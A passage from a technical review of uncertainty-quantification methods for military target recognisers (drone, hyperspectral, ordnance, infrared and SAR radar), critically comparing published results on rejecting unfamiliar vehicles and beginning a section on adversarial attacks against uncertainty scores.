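For CIFAR-10, the researchers set a penalty of 1 for confusing two animals or two vehicles, 10 for calling an animal a vehicle and 50 for calling a vehicle an animal. The best version reduced the average penalty to 2.58, from 10.37 for the 2018 network, with almost the same accuracy. An ordinary network trained to avoid errors with high penalties reached 4.92.

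The cost table has no row for objects outside the listed classes. Sensoy and colleagues acknowledge that the safeguard has little effect when a false prediction comes with low uncertainty. If the network produced 40 units of evidence that an unlisted tank was a "T-72", the tank would therefore keep that label.

### Drones, birds and noisy sensors

Cameras that watch for drones often raise false alarms over birds. In *Uncertainty Quantification-Based Unmanned Aircraft System Detection using Deep Ensembles* (2022), Sahay, Birch and colleagues combined several object detectors and tested them on images from deployed cameras. They report low false-alarm rates on wildlife and much lower error rates than single detectors. The public abstract gives no figures and does not specify whether the training images included birds. If they did, the result shows better recognition of a known nuisance, which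 is useful but is not evidence that the method can flag unfamiliar targets.

A related journal article, *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems Using Deep Ensembles* (2022), reports high uncertainty on OOD images and low uncertainty on familiar ones, though its abstract also gives no figures. The abstract defines OOD images as familiar test images that the researchers deliberately perturbed, so the test involved covariate shift but no new types of aircraft.

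Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories have continued with ensembles and simulated drone images. In *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*, Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026) find images with high uncertainty, generate more like them and retrain the model. In their preliminary results, the model is less often correct when its uncertainty is high. They list as an open question what level of uncertainty should trigger an alert, and the DAIS promise depends on the answer. They also leave open whether military and civilian airspace need different levels and which features of a scene cause the uncertainty.

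Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) report the most detailed figures in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*. They gave existing drone detectors evidential outputs and tested them on thermal video, paired colour and infrared video, and a combination of video, sound and radio signals. With noise added to the video and sound, the evidential version classified 97.2% of quarter-second segments correctly, compared with 92.4% for the best baseline. The table shows how well the uncertainty mass ranked wrong answers above right ones, on the same scale as an AUROC. Its simpler score is entropy in the first two rows and one minus the detection score in the rest.

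| Test | Uncertainty mass | Simpler score |
|---|---|---|
| Video, sound and radio, averaged | 0.880 | 0.942 |
| Video, sound and radio, Dempster's rule | 0.935 | 0.942 |
| Colour and infrared, averaged | 0.960 | 0.957 |
| Colour and infrared, Dempster's rule | 0.972 | 0.959 |
| Colour and infrared, confident detections only | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The values near 0.96 mostly reflect easy errors that already had low detection scores. Among confident detections, where a warning matters most, the uncertainty mass did worse than the detection score. The test set for video, sound and radio had just 33 independent clips, and the errors fell in only four to eight of them.

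Using the uncertainty score to discard detections or ignore sensors also gave poor results. On thermal video, a threshold on the detector's uncertainty mass removed 17 correct detections and one false one. It did reduce the number of empty frames with a box drawn on them from 290 to 117, but the original detector, without evidential outputs, drew boxes on only 80. In the test with three kinds of sensor, the software temporarily ignored a sensor once its uncertainty rose too high. Even with clean inputs, it ignored the microphones for 53.9% of segments, and accuracy fell from 99.0% to 97.4%.

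Golovchits and colleagues tested a condition close to the situation that DAIS described, in which the system's output is no longer reliable. They added noise to all three kinds of input and fused the results with Dempster's rule. The system then classified nearly every segment as "drone" and was right 63.9% of the time, about the share of segments that contained drones. Its calibration error was 0.328, so its average confidence was about 97% if it was overconfident at every confidence level. Under Dempster's rule, the fused uncertainty mass cannot exceed that of the most certain sensor, which helped to hide the failure of every sensor in this test.

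### Hyperspectral targets under new atmospheres

A hyperspectral sensor can identify a material by its spectrum, but the atmosphere and the angle of the sun alter what the sensor receives. In *Hyperspectral Image Target Detection Using Deep Ensembles for Robust Uncertainty Quantification*, Sahay, Ries and colleagues tested this covariate shift in the simulated scene with green discs that Ries and colleagues also used. They trained on one half of the scene at noon in a mid-latitude summer atmosphere, and tested on the other half under three atmospheres and at three times of day.

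A pixel counted as high-confidence if an 80% interval for its target probability lay entirely above 0.8 or below 0.2. The table gives the share of such pixels for a Bayesian network and for two ensembles of ten networks each. The dense ensemble used small, fully connected networks, and the convolutional one used larger networks that compare neighbouring inputs.

| Test scene | Bayesian network | Dense ensemble | Convolutional ensemble |
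|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-latitude summer, 12:00 (as in training) | 81% | 99% | 91% |
| Sub-Arctic summer, 12:00 | 66% | 99% | 90% |
| Sub-Arctic summer, 15:45 | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| Tropical, 14:30 | 50% | 96% | 91% |

The Bayesian network's confidence fell in the tropical atmosphere. The ensembles' confidence hardly changed, which may be appropriate if they still detected targets well. In one unfamiliar sub-Arctic scene, the ensembles' AUROC for very faint targets was 0.09 to 0.11 higher than the Bayesian network's. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, however, the Bayesian network detected more targets than the dense ensemble, averaged over all nine scenes. Sahay and colleagues conclude that the dense ensemble may be overconfident, and they prefer the convolutional ensemble.

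The way they calculated the intervals probably explains much of the difference. For an ensemble of B members with average ȳ and standard deviation s, the 80% interval was

ȳ ± 1.28 s/√B

Because the interval is calculated by dividing the standard deviation by √B, it measures how precisely B members estimate the average of all such networks, not how much the members disagree. Its width shrinks towards zero as members are added, however much they disagree. If ten members give an average probability of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the interval runs from 0.82 to 0.98 and the pixel counts as high-confidence. Without the division by √B, the interval would start at 0.64 and the pixel would not count.

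Results from the other study of the scene fit this explanation. Ries and colleagues also used an ensemble of similarly small networks, but found 71% of pixels to be high-confidence, compared with 99% for Sahay and colleagues. The Bayesian figure was 81% in both studies. Training details also differed, so the interval may not explain the whole gap between the ensemble results. In the two-class simulation by Ries and colleagues, the ensembles' 90% intervals contained the true probability only 48% of the time, and the dropout intervals 67%. Both kinds of interval also widened more slowly than the Bayesian network's as distance from the training data increased.

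The target was always the same green paint. In *Quantifying uncertainty in machine learning for hyperspectral target detection and identification*, by contrast, Klein, Carr and colleagues (2022) were concerned about new materials as well as new conditions. They compared dropout, ensembles and variational networks, which learn an approximate distribution for each weight, on familiar, noisy and out-of-distribution (OOD) data. They also compared an ensemble with a standard linear method on airborne long-wave infrared images of real targets. The public abstract gives no results and does not specify whether the OOD data included materials missing from the training set.

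### Landmines and unexploded ordnance

Lekhak and colleagues' 2025 study of dropout for ordnance used 5,952 simulated images in four classes. All four classes were in both the training and test images, so the study did not test how the uncertainty score responds to an unfamiliar munition. Lekhak and colleagues showed the score for individual images, but did not report an AUROC or compare dropout with another uncertainty score.

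The noisy images had to come from the training set, because the public dataset has noise only there. Four of the five examples had low uncertainty and the fifth had 0.839. All five labels were right, so the fifth would be a false alarm if the threshold were below that value.

The score seems to use the network's raw outputs before softmax (logits), because 0.839 is too large for a score based on the variance of probabilities. The variance of one probability cannot exceed 0.25, and the variances of four class probabilities cannot add up to more than 0.75. If so, the score's scale depends on the size of the logits, and an engineer could not reuse one network's threshold on another. Lekhak and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and suggest setting thresholds with real data.

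### Vehicles held out of the Army's infrared images

The Army's public target recognition dataset, distributed by the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC), contains visible and mid-wave infrared video of military and civilian vehicles. Researchers can directly test whether a method flags unfamiliar targets by leaving a vehicle type out of training and including it in the test.

In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), including two co-authors from the Army Research Laboratory, chose five of eight vehicle types at random as familiar and treated the other three as unfamiliar. They then repeated the experiment with different choices. Their method adds a yes-or-no classifier for each familiar type. If the main network labels a target "T-72", the T-72 classifier accepts or rejects that label. The table gives the AUROC on thermal images, with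 the highest softmax probability as the baseline.

| Range | Softmax | Added classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.943 | 0.963 |
| 2,000 m | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| 3,000 m | 0.861 | 0.875 |
| All three together | 0.920 | 0.929 |

Plain softmax did almost as well as the new method. Both did worse at 3,000 metres, where the vehicles appear small. The standard deviation there was 0.07 to 0.09, several times larger than the difference between the two methods.

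*Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) used eleven vehicle types and fixed splits. The team trained a second network on the same familiar images to output 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. They standardised its outputs for each class and multiplied them by the main network's probabilities. A vehicle counts as unfamiliar if the largest product is below a threshold. The baseline is again the highest softmax probability from a carefully trained network.

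| Familiar types | Unfamiliar types | Softmax | Two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven military types | T-72, ZSU-23, pickup, sport utility vehicle | 0.796 | 0.897 |
| Tracked | Wheeled | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Wheeled | Tracked | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Softmax performed close to chance when the unfamiliar vehicles were wheeled and much better when they were tracked, so a result from one choice of held-out types is a poor guide to results from another. Only the first split resembles the confuser problem, because it tests whether an unfamiliar tank can be distinguished from familiar tracked vehicles such as the BMP-2. But its AUROC pools the tank with a pickup truck, and the AUROC for the tank alone could be higher or lower.

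Even the better AUROC values would be hard to use because of false alarms. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar vehicles followed bell curves of equal width, catching 95% of unfamiliar vehicles would mean flagging about 44% of familiar ones at an AUROC of 0.897 and 69% at 0.79. The main networks also misclassified many familiar vehicles. In the split that treated wheeled vehicles as familiar, Cuellar and colleagues classified only 70% of them correctly.

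The two groups' softmax results differ widely for the same dataset. The splits differed, and Safaei and colleagues enlarged each vehicle to 224 × 224 pixels, while Cuellar and colleagues used 32 × 32. Near-duplicate frames may also have contributed. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) describes the videos, recorded in 2006, as having similar, stationary backgrounds and almost identical successive frames. If one frame is used for training and the next for testing, the network has in effect already learned the test images of familiar vehicles but not those of unfamiliar ones, which makes the AUROC too high. Neither group explains how it divided the frames.

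### How the tests compare with the promise

| Images | Methods | Target types held out | Change between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, camera (2022) | Ensembles | None reported | Perturbed images |
| Drones, several sensors (2026) | Evidential | None | Added noise |
| Hyperspectral, simulated | Ensembles | None | Atmosphere, time of day |
| Hyperspectral (2022) | Dropout, ensembles, variational | Not specified in abstract | Noise, other OOD data |
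| Ordnance, simulated (2025) | Dropout | None | Noise, deliberate perturbation |
| Infrared vehicles (2022) | Softmax, added classifiers | Three of eight | None reported |
| Infrared vehicles (2025) | Softmax, second network | Four to six of eleven | None reported |

DAIS attributed the loss of reliability to changes in the operational environment since training. The simulated atmospheres come closest to such a change, and the ensembles' confidence barely shifted under them. No study with published figures tested a trained recogniser at a new real site, in a new season or with a different sensor. The infrared studies did not either, although their dataset has both visible and thermal video of the same vehicles.

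Existing data would be enough for the missing comparison. An engineer could train a dropout network, an ensemble and an evidential network on the seven familiar types chosen by Cuellar and colleagues, keep each video entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, and report results for the T-72 separately. Softmax's score of 0.796 is a rough baseline, but the engineer would have to measure it again on the cleaner split.

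## Rejection of confuser vehicles in radar images

Several groups have tested radar recognisers on vehicle types missing from the training data, which most of the optical and infrared studies did not do. The radar groups mostly used scores based on softmax probabilities or distances between features. The main ensemble study used a score other than disagreement between its networks. No published study appears to compare Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and evidential networks on the same held-out radar vehicles.

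### Why radar images are a hard case

In a SAR image, a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points beside a shadow. The points come from surfaces and corners that reflect the radar pulse back to the antenna, so the pattern changes when the vehicle turns or the aircraft flies higher. Interference between echoes adds a grainy noise called speckle. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (Lee and Kim, 2024) notes that this noise and the clutter around a vehicle make different vehicle types look alike.

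*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured how viewing angle affects recognition accuracy on ATRNet-STAR, a newer radar dataset with 40 models of civilian vehicle. Every network had the same number of training images per vehicle model, and only the angles above the horizon at which those images were taken differed. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Networks trained at a single angle reached 83% to 89% at that same angle. Spreading the training images over more angles did not improve accuracy.

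Real image libraries have gaps, so Shaya also included training images at the test angle for most vehicle models but withheld them for a few. With a gap of 45°, accuracy on those few was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no model had images at the test angle. The networks mislabelled most images of those few as models with better coverage. An unlisted vehicle could be mislabelled in the same way, since it has no training images at any angle.

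Networks can also learn to recognise the ground around a vehicle. Shaya blanked out the centre of each MSTAR image, leaving only a strip of background 16 pixels wide, and trained a network on the strips. It labelled 73.3% of test images correctly, compared with 99.1% for whole images and 10% for guessing. When the scenery changed between training and testing on ATRNet-STAR, removing the background raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%.

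The background complicates any confuser test on MSTAR. If a held-out vehicle stood on the same ground as a listed one, the background could make it look familiar. If the radar imaged it somewhere else, a score could flag the image because of the ground rather than the vehicle. An AUROC does not show whether the background affected the result, but repeating the test with the background masked would.

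Measured images are also scarce, because each added vehicle, angle and operating condition makes collecting them more expensive. Engineers therefore simulate images by tracing radar rays as they bounce off a three-dimensional model of the vehicle, but the simulated images do not quite match real ones. When Rainey and colleagues trained networks only on clean simulated images, average accuracy on measured images of the same ten vehicles was between 11% and 26%. Adding random noise to the training images raised it to between 73% and 92%.

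The noise was so strong that the training images barely resembled radar images, simulated or real. Rainey and colleagues suggest that the noise made the networks less sensitive to the background and to individual pixels. They chose its strength by measuring accuracy on real images, so even this recogniser, trained entirely on simulated images, needed some real ones.

### Confusers inside and outside the library

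Flynn and colleagues, two of whom work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, divide vehicles into three groups:

- mission targets, which the recogniser should name
- in-library confusers, which it trains on only as examples to reject
- out-of-library confusers, which are absent from training and appear only in the test

A common lorry could be an in-library confuser, because engineers can collect images of it in advance. Only out-of-library confusers count as unfamiliar targets here. The experiment used ten mission targets and three in-library confusers. The other vehicle types in an extended version of SAMPLE were the out-of-library confusers.

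The score is the magnitude of the 128 features that enter the network's final layer:

F = √(h₁² + … + h₁₂₈²)

Training raises F for mission targets by adding max(50 − F, 0)² to the loss, and lowers it for in-library confusers by adding F², with both terms multiplied by the same fixed weight. Another part of the loss rewards the right label for mission targets and equal probabilities for in-library confusers. In use, the recogniser rejects any image whose F is below a threshold. As in a Prior Network, the training data include examples to reject, and a weak output indicates that the image matches nothing on the list.

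Flynn and colleagues trained on simulated images plus 0 to 250 measured ones, in steps of 50. For each number of measured images, they trained 25 networks from different random starting weights. They averaged the networks' logits to choose a label and their feature magnitudes to decide whether to reject an image. In the last column of the table, which covers all vehicles, a rejected confuser counts as correct.

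| Measured training images | Networks | AUROC | Accuracy, mission targets | Accuracy, all vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.823 | 43% | 41% |
| 0 | 25 | 0.797 | 35% | 32% |
| 250 | 1 | 0.912 | 86% | 71% |
| 250 | 25 | 0.952 | 92% | 74% |

The ensemble was better on every metric with 250 measured images but worse on every metric with none. Measured images also helped more than extra networks did. Adding 250 of them raised a single network's AUROC by 0.089, and then adding 24 more networks raised it by a further 0.040.

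The fall in accuracy without measured images probably comes from errors that the networks shared. The single network trained only on simulation strongly favoured a few labels, and averaging does not remove a bias that all the networks have. Flynn and colleagues' explanation that ensembling reinforced the networks' poor performance fits better than their suggestion that more networks added randomness, because averaging normally reduces randomness.

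The fall in AUROC is less certain. According to the paper's text, ensembling improved the AUROC for every amount of measured data, which contradicts its table. The comparison also uses only one individual network, which may have been better than average. In a variant, a small extra network combined the 25 sets of logits. By the paper's formula, this should not affect the average feature magnitude, yet the AUROC without measured images was 0.813 instead of 0.797. The 0.026 fall in AUROC is not much larger than this unexplained difference.

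Part of the improvement from adding measured images may also have come from the confusers they included rather than from their realism. If the ten mission targets were the ten types that SAMPLE simulates, the in-library confusers probably had no simulated images, so the networks trained without measured images would have had no examples to reject.

The choice of score matters most when judging deep ensembles. An average feature magnitude does not measure disagreement between networks. Two networks with magnitudes of 45 and 5 have the same average as two that both give 25, although only the first pair disagrees. Flynn and colleagues found that averaging can improve a magnitude score, but they did not test mutual information or any other standard ensemble score. They could have calculated one from the same 25 networks without further training.

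Even the best result, from the ensemble trained with 250 measured images, included many errors. The ensemble labeled 92% of mission targets correctly when it had to choose a label, but only 74% of its decisions were correct once confusers were included. Many confusers passed the threshold and received one of two particular labels. If confuser and mission-target scores were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that flagged 95% of confusers would also flag about 24% of mission targets at the ensemble's AUROC of 0.952, and about 39% at the single network's 0.912.

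The threshold was also easier to set than it would be in the field. Flynn and colleagues chose the value that maximized the difference between the share of confusers caught and the share of mission targets wrongly flagged. Finding that value requires images of confusers, and an engineer by definition has no images of out-of-library confusers.

### Unusual images that the network labels correctly

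Rainey and colleagues, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, investigated whether an outlier detector could warn that a recogniser was likely to make mistakes. Their detector compares a new image with the training images in the network's feature space:

- scale each image's 256 features so that the feature vector has length 1
- find the distance from each training image to its nearest neighbour among the others
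- set the threshold at the distance that 99% of training images do not exceed
- flag a new image if its nearest training image is farther away than that

The score in the confuser experiment is the feature magnitude alone. The nearest-neighbour detector scales every vector to length 1, which removes the magnitude and leaves only the direction. It would therefore accept an unlisted tank with weak features that point in the same direction as a T-72's, although a magnitude test might reject that tank.

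The researchers examined four of their fifty networks in detail. All four had trained on the noisy simulated images, and the table gives the range across them.

| Test images | Flagged | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, clean | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured, similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured, 30° above the horizon | 82–96% | 26–81% |
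| Photographs of small objects | 100% | – |
| Random noise | 100% | – |

The detector flagged many more of the clean simulated images than of the measured ones, although the networks labelled the clean images more accurately. This is probably because the networks had trained only on images with heavy noise, so clean images were unfamiliar even though they were easier to label. An operator who took a high rate of flags as a sign of poor accuracy would have distrusted the dataset that the networks labelled more accurately.

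At 30°, the detector flagged the most images (96%) for the most accurate network, which labelled 81% correctly. It flagged 88% of images for another network, which labelled only 26% correctly.

Among the measured images at similar angles, the flag gave some indication of which labels were wrong. The four networks labelled 52% to 78% of flagged images correctly, compared with 76% to 92% of the rest. For the most accurate network, the detector flagged 432 of 1,345 images. These were 96 of the network's 172 errors and 336 images it had labelled correctly. Rejecting all 432 would have raised accuracy on accepted images from 87% to 92%, but left about a third of the images without a label.

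Detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore different from detecting errors, and a threshold chosen for one may work poorly for the other. The same applies to dropout, ensemble and evidential scores, since a new sensor or angle can raise them without making the predicted label wrong. The experiment's only new classes were household objects and noise, so it does not show how well a nearest-neighbour detector rejects confuser vehicles.

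### Outlier training and held-out vehicles

Inkawhich, also of the Air Force Research Laboratory, tested held-out vehicles on a recogniser that had only one to 25 labelled images of each listed type. To make up for this, its feature extractor first learned from about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, of which 90% showed ship-like objects and none showed MSTAR vehicles. A small classifier then learned to label MSTAR vehicles from the extracted features.

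Some classifiers also had outlier training, which taught them to be confident on the labelled vehicles and to give every label the same probability on the unlabelled images. The score was the highest softmax probability after dividing the logits by 100. In each run, seven of the ten MSTAR types were known and the other three were held out. The table gives the AUROC with 25 labelled images per type, averaged over 250 runs.

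| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Outlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out MSTAR vehicles | 0.817 | 0.840 |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 0.683 | 0.973 |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 0.525 | 0.872 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.222 | 0.958 |
| Random noise | 0.213 | 0.995 |

After ordinary training, held-out vehicles were the easiest unfamiliar inputs to detect. The classifier was usually more confident about digits and noise than about the vehicles it was trained on, so the AUROC for digits and noise was far below 0.5. Outlier training reversed this order and made held-out vehicles the hardest to detect, as is usually expected of inputs that resemble the training data.

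Outlier training raised the AUROC by only 0.023 for held-out vehicles, which matter most to a military user, compared with 0.736 for digits. The outlier images were mostly ships, and learning to reject ships may not teach a classifier much about the differences between armoured vehicles. Adding images of the known vehicles helped far more. With outlier training, the AUROC for held-out vehicles rose from 0.560 with one image per known type to 0.672 with five, 0.762 with ten and 0.840 with 25, while it stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 for digits.

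Inkawhich then compared scores for known vehicles at 15° and 30° with scores for held-out vehicles at 15°. Known vehicles at 15°, the familiar angle, had clearly higher confidence than the held-out vehicles, but known vehicles at 30° did not. A threshold strict enough to catch most held-out vehicles would also flag most known vehicles at 30°, and a looser threshold would miss many of the held-out vehicles.

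Many of those flags would remove correct labels. In a separate test with four known types and 25 images of each, the classifier with outlier training labelled 81% of images at 30° correctly. A single score cannot distinguish a new class from covariate shift if both lower confidence by the same amount. A recogniser usually has the aircraft's height and position, so engineers could in principle set a separate threshold for each viewing angle. That would keep the false-alarm rate steady, but it would not make the overlapping scores easier to separate.

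### Distance and density detectors

The radar tests also include detectors that need only one trained network and measure how far an image lies from the training data in feature space. Lee and Kim compared five of them on MSTAR, using a quarter of the usual training images. In one test, the known vehicles were the 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70, and the unfamiliar ones were the D7 bulldozer, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131 truck and ZSU-23. They then swapped the two groups.

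The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features h lie from a class average μ, and counts a difference for less in directions where the features normally vary a lot:

d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. The correlation detector measures how closely the pattern of features matches that of known vehicles. OpenMax uses distances from class centres to add an "unknown" label to the softmax output. ViM adds a logit for the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data. The table gives the AUROC.

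| Detector | 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2 and BTRs known | D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131 and ZSU-23 known |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.910 | 0.449 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.878 | 0.631 |
| Correlation | 0.807 | 0.656 |
| ViM | 0.749 | 0.506 |
| OpenMax | 0.742 | 0.615 |

Swapping the groups made every detector worse and changed their ranking. The highest softmax probability separated the groups well before the swap but poorly after it. The Mahalanobis distance went from best to worst, performing worse than random guessing, so an engineer who had run only the first test would have chosen the detector that did worst in the second.

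As a partial remedy, Lee and Kim propose applying the detectors to differences between feature vectors. Subtracting a training image's features from a test image's should cancel shared clutter. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.449 to 0.631 in the swapped test but lowered it from 0.910 to 0.869 in the original test. For nearest neighbours, the AUROC fell in both tests. The change made the Mahalanobis detector less dependent on the choice of vehicles, but it did not make any detector reliable on both groups.

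Thresholds caused a separate problem. Lee and Kim set them at the largest distance found among the training images, which requires no images of unfamiliar vehicles. With all the training images and the first group known, the Mahalanobis detector separated unfamiliar vehicles from known ones well, with an AUROC of 0.929. But the threshold was so loose that the detector rejected only 9% of unfamiliar vehicles, while accepting 99% of known ones. With a tenth of the images, the AUROC was still 0.849, but under the same rule the detector rejected every unfamiliar vehicle and 98% of the known ones.

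An operator would have found both systems useless, even though their AUROC values look respectable. Dropout, ensemble and evidential scores also need thresholds, so they could fail in the same way. Setting the threshold on images of known vehicles kept out of training would help, because a network's features often fit its training images more closely than new images of the same vehicles. However, this leaves fewer measured images for training, and they are already scarce.

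A classifier can be trained to reject confusers without real examples of them. In *A Comprehensive Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) generate artificial outliers near the boundaries between known classes, at points where the modelled density of the data is low. They also refine the scores with a nearest-neighbour term, and report significantly better rejection than existing methods on several SAR datasets. Because the artificial outliers lie between known classes, this method does not directly train the classifier to reject a confuser whose features fall inside the T-72 cluster.

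### Dropout, Bayesian and evidential scores

Researchers have applied Monte Carlo dropout to SAR images, but mostly for other tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data Fusion Classifier for Ship-Wake Detection* (2024) describes a network that classifies simulated images of the sea by whether they contain a ship's wake. The dataset had 224 images, 134 of them for training. The researchers rotated the training images in steps of 45° and tested the network on rotations of 30°, 60° and 105°, so the test involved covariate shift but no new class.

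They applied dropout at a rate of 0.5 in the fully connected layers near the output and ran 100 passes per image. Compared with the ordinary network, averaging the passes lowered a measure of agreement between predicted and true labels by about 1% on average across the radar bands and their combinations. The standard deviation of the passes, which is the usual dropout score, was also poor at flagging unfamiliar images. Its values for wakes at new angles overlapped with those for ordinary images without a wake, especially in one of the three radar bands.

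The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test worked better. It compares all 100 outputs for an image with the outputs on validation images at familiar angles, and measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max |C₁(p) − C₂(p)|

where C(p) is the share of outputs at or below the probability p. D is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For one wake, D was 0.47 at a familiar angle and 1.0 after a rotation of 30°. The researchers treated an image as out-of-distribution if D was above 0.9 for both the "wake" and the "no wake" reference. The agreement measure then rose by 12.5% on average, although it fell by 11.5% in the band where the standard deviation had done poorly.

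The improvement seems to come more from the level of the outputs than from their spread. At familiar angles, the network gave wakes a probability close to 1 and empty sea one close to 0. Any image with outputs in between had a high D, even if all 100 passes agreed. An ordinary network's probabilities also moved towards the middle at new angles, so simply rejecting middling probabilities might have worked as well without dropout.

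The task also made the rule unusually easy to apply. Rotation hardly changed images of empty sea, so the researchers could assume that anything out-of-distribution was a wake. They chose the threshold of 0.9 arbitrarily. If a classifier for ten vehicle types gave an unlisted tank a probability near 1 for "T-72", the test would treat the output pattern as familiar and accept the label.

*X-Fake* (2024) uses dropout to examine the gap between simulated and measured SAR images. Its network evaluates simulated images and has dropout before every convolutional layer, so the features also change with each pass. The uncertainty score adds the variance of the class probabilities to the variance of the predicted viewing direction. The method is suited to checking training data for simulated vehicles that a recogniser cannot interpret, but it does not test the rejection of new vehicle types.

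The 2021 University of Pretoria dissertation *Improved explainability through uncertainty estimation in automatic target recognition of SAR images* reports that a variational Bayesian network labelled 93.1% of MSTAR vehicles correctly, compared with 96.8% for a similar ordinary network, though the Bayesian network was less overconfident on out-of-distribution data. The journal version, *Feedback-Assisted Automatic Target and Clutter Discrimination Using a Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network* (2022), compares uncertainty on familiar and unfamiliar vehicles using two example images, which are too few to give a detection rate.

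The journal article also describes a larger experiment on finding vehicles in wide radar scenes. The researchers trained the network on targets from MSTAR and clutter from four scenes in a NATO dataset, which was recorded with a different sensor. The network then searched those NATO scenes and produced a map of its uncertainty, which was highest over the real targets. The researchers explain that the variance is always largest for the label the network chooses. A threshold on this map would therefore withhold many correct detections.

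The training data may have contributed, because all the targets came from one sensor and all the clutter from another, so the network could have learned to tell the sensors apart. The uncertainty was more useful for selecting images for retraining. Retraining on errors that the network had made with low uncertainty improved recall by 11.8% and reduced the false-alarm rate by 7.1%. However, someone has to identify those errors first, so this method cannot protect a system the first time it encounters an unfamiliar vehicle.

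*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation SAR Target Recognition Based on Evidential Deep Learning* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) also uses evidential networks in a supporting role. The recogniser starts with labelled simulated images and unlabelled measured ones. It labels the measured images itself, keeps the labels with low uncertainty and trains on those. This addresses the gap between simulated and measured images, and the researchers report excellent recognition performance.

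The procedure is risky if the measured images include confusers. An unlisted tank that produces plenty of evidence for "T-72" would pass the filter, and the recogniser would then train on it as a T-72. After that, it would probably misclassify such tanks with even more confidence. Testing only on listed vehicles would not reveal this problem.

None of these projects fills the gap in the evidence on held-out vehicles. Lee and Kim list Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles among the available detectors but tested neither, and they warn that Bayesian methods can be too slow for practical use. Kulkarni and Reddy compared an ensemble with an evidential network, but they used simulated car radar and did not include a new class of target. A 2025 review, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, still lists uncertainty quantification as a direction for future research.

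Results from separate studies cannot replace a direct comparison, because the studies used different vehicles and different amounts of training data. The AUROC for held-out vehicles was 0.840 for softmax confidence after outlier training, 0.910 for the Mahalanobis distance in its better test and 0.952 for the average feature magnitude of 25 networks. Swapping the known and unfamiliar groups changed the Mahalanobis result by 0.461, about four times the gap between the highest and lowest of these three values.

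## Adversarial tests that try to lower the uncertainty score

The confuser vehicles in the radar tests resembled listed targets by chance, but an opponent can deliberately show the sensor objects that keep the uncertainty score low. A threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar vehicles when they turn up without regard to the score may catch almost none if an opponent learns what the missed 5% have in common and sends only vehicles like them.

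Researchers usually try to lower the uncertainty score with adversarial perturbations, which are small image changes computed to alter a network's output. Most tests assume an attacker who knows the whole network, including its weights, but may change the image only slightly.

### Three aims

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish attacks that lower uncertainty from attacks that raise it. Together with ordinary attacks on the label, this gives an opponent three possible aims:

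- a wrong label, such as "truck" for a listed T-72
- false familiarity, where an unlisted tank gets a low uncertainty score
- false warnings, where listed vehicles get such high scores that operators have more flags than they can check

An attack that aims to change the label may also raise the uncertainty score and so be detected, which is why some researchers have proposed uncertainty as a defence. Making an unfamiliar target seem familiar is simpler in one respect, because a tank of a type that isn't among the classifier's classes already gets a wrong label, and the opponent only has to keep the score low.

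### Attacks on the label

Kopetzki and colleagues attacked four Dirichlet-based networks trained on CIFAR-10, one of them distilled from an ensemble. The attacks tried only to change the predicted label. The table shows how well the uncertainty score separated right answers from wrong ones under attack, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve in per cent. The column headings give the largest change allowed to an image, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences in pixel values.

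| Network | No attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network of 2018 | 97.9 | 85.9 | 57.2 | 10.2 |
| Posterior Network | 98.7 | 88.6 | 56.2 | 7.8 |
| Prior Network | 92.9 | 77.7 | 60.5 | 37.6 |
| Distilled ensemble | 97.6 | 91.8 | 78.3 | 18.1 |

Even the largest of these changes is hard to notice. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attack spreads the change evenly, each value moves by less than 0.01.

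The evidential network's fall from 97.9 to 10.2 reflects lost classification accuracy as well as a less reliable uncertainty score. The values fit a measure of the share of accepted answers that are right, averaged over possible thresholds, which drops when an attack leaves fewer right answers to accept. With a perfect uncertainty score, the measure would still reach 100, because the remaining right answers would rank ahead of every wrong one. The cause makes little difference to an operator, since roughly nine in ten accepted labels on the attacked images were wrong.

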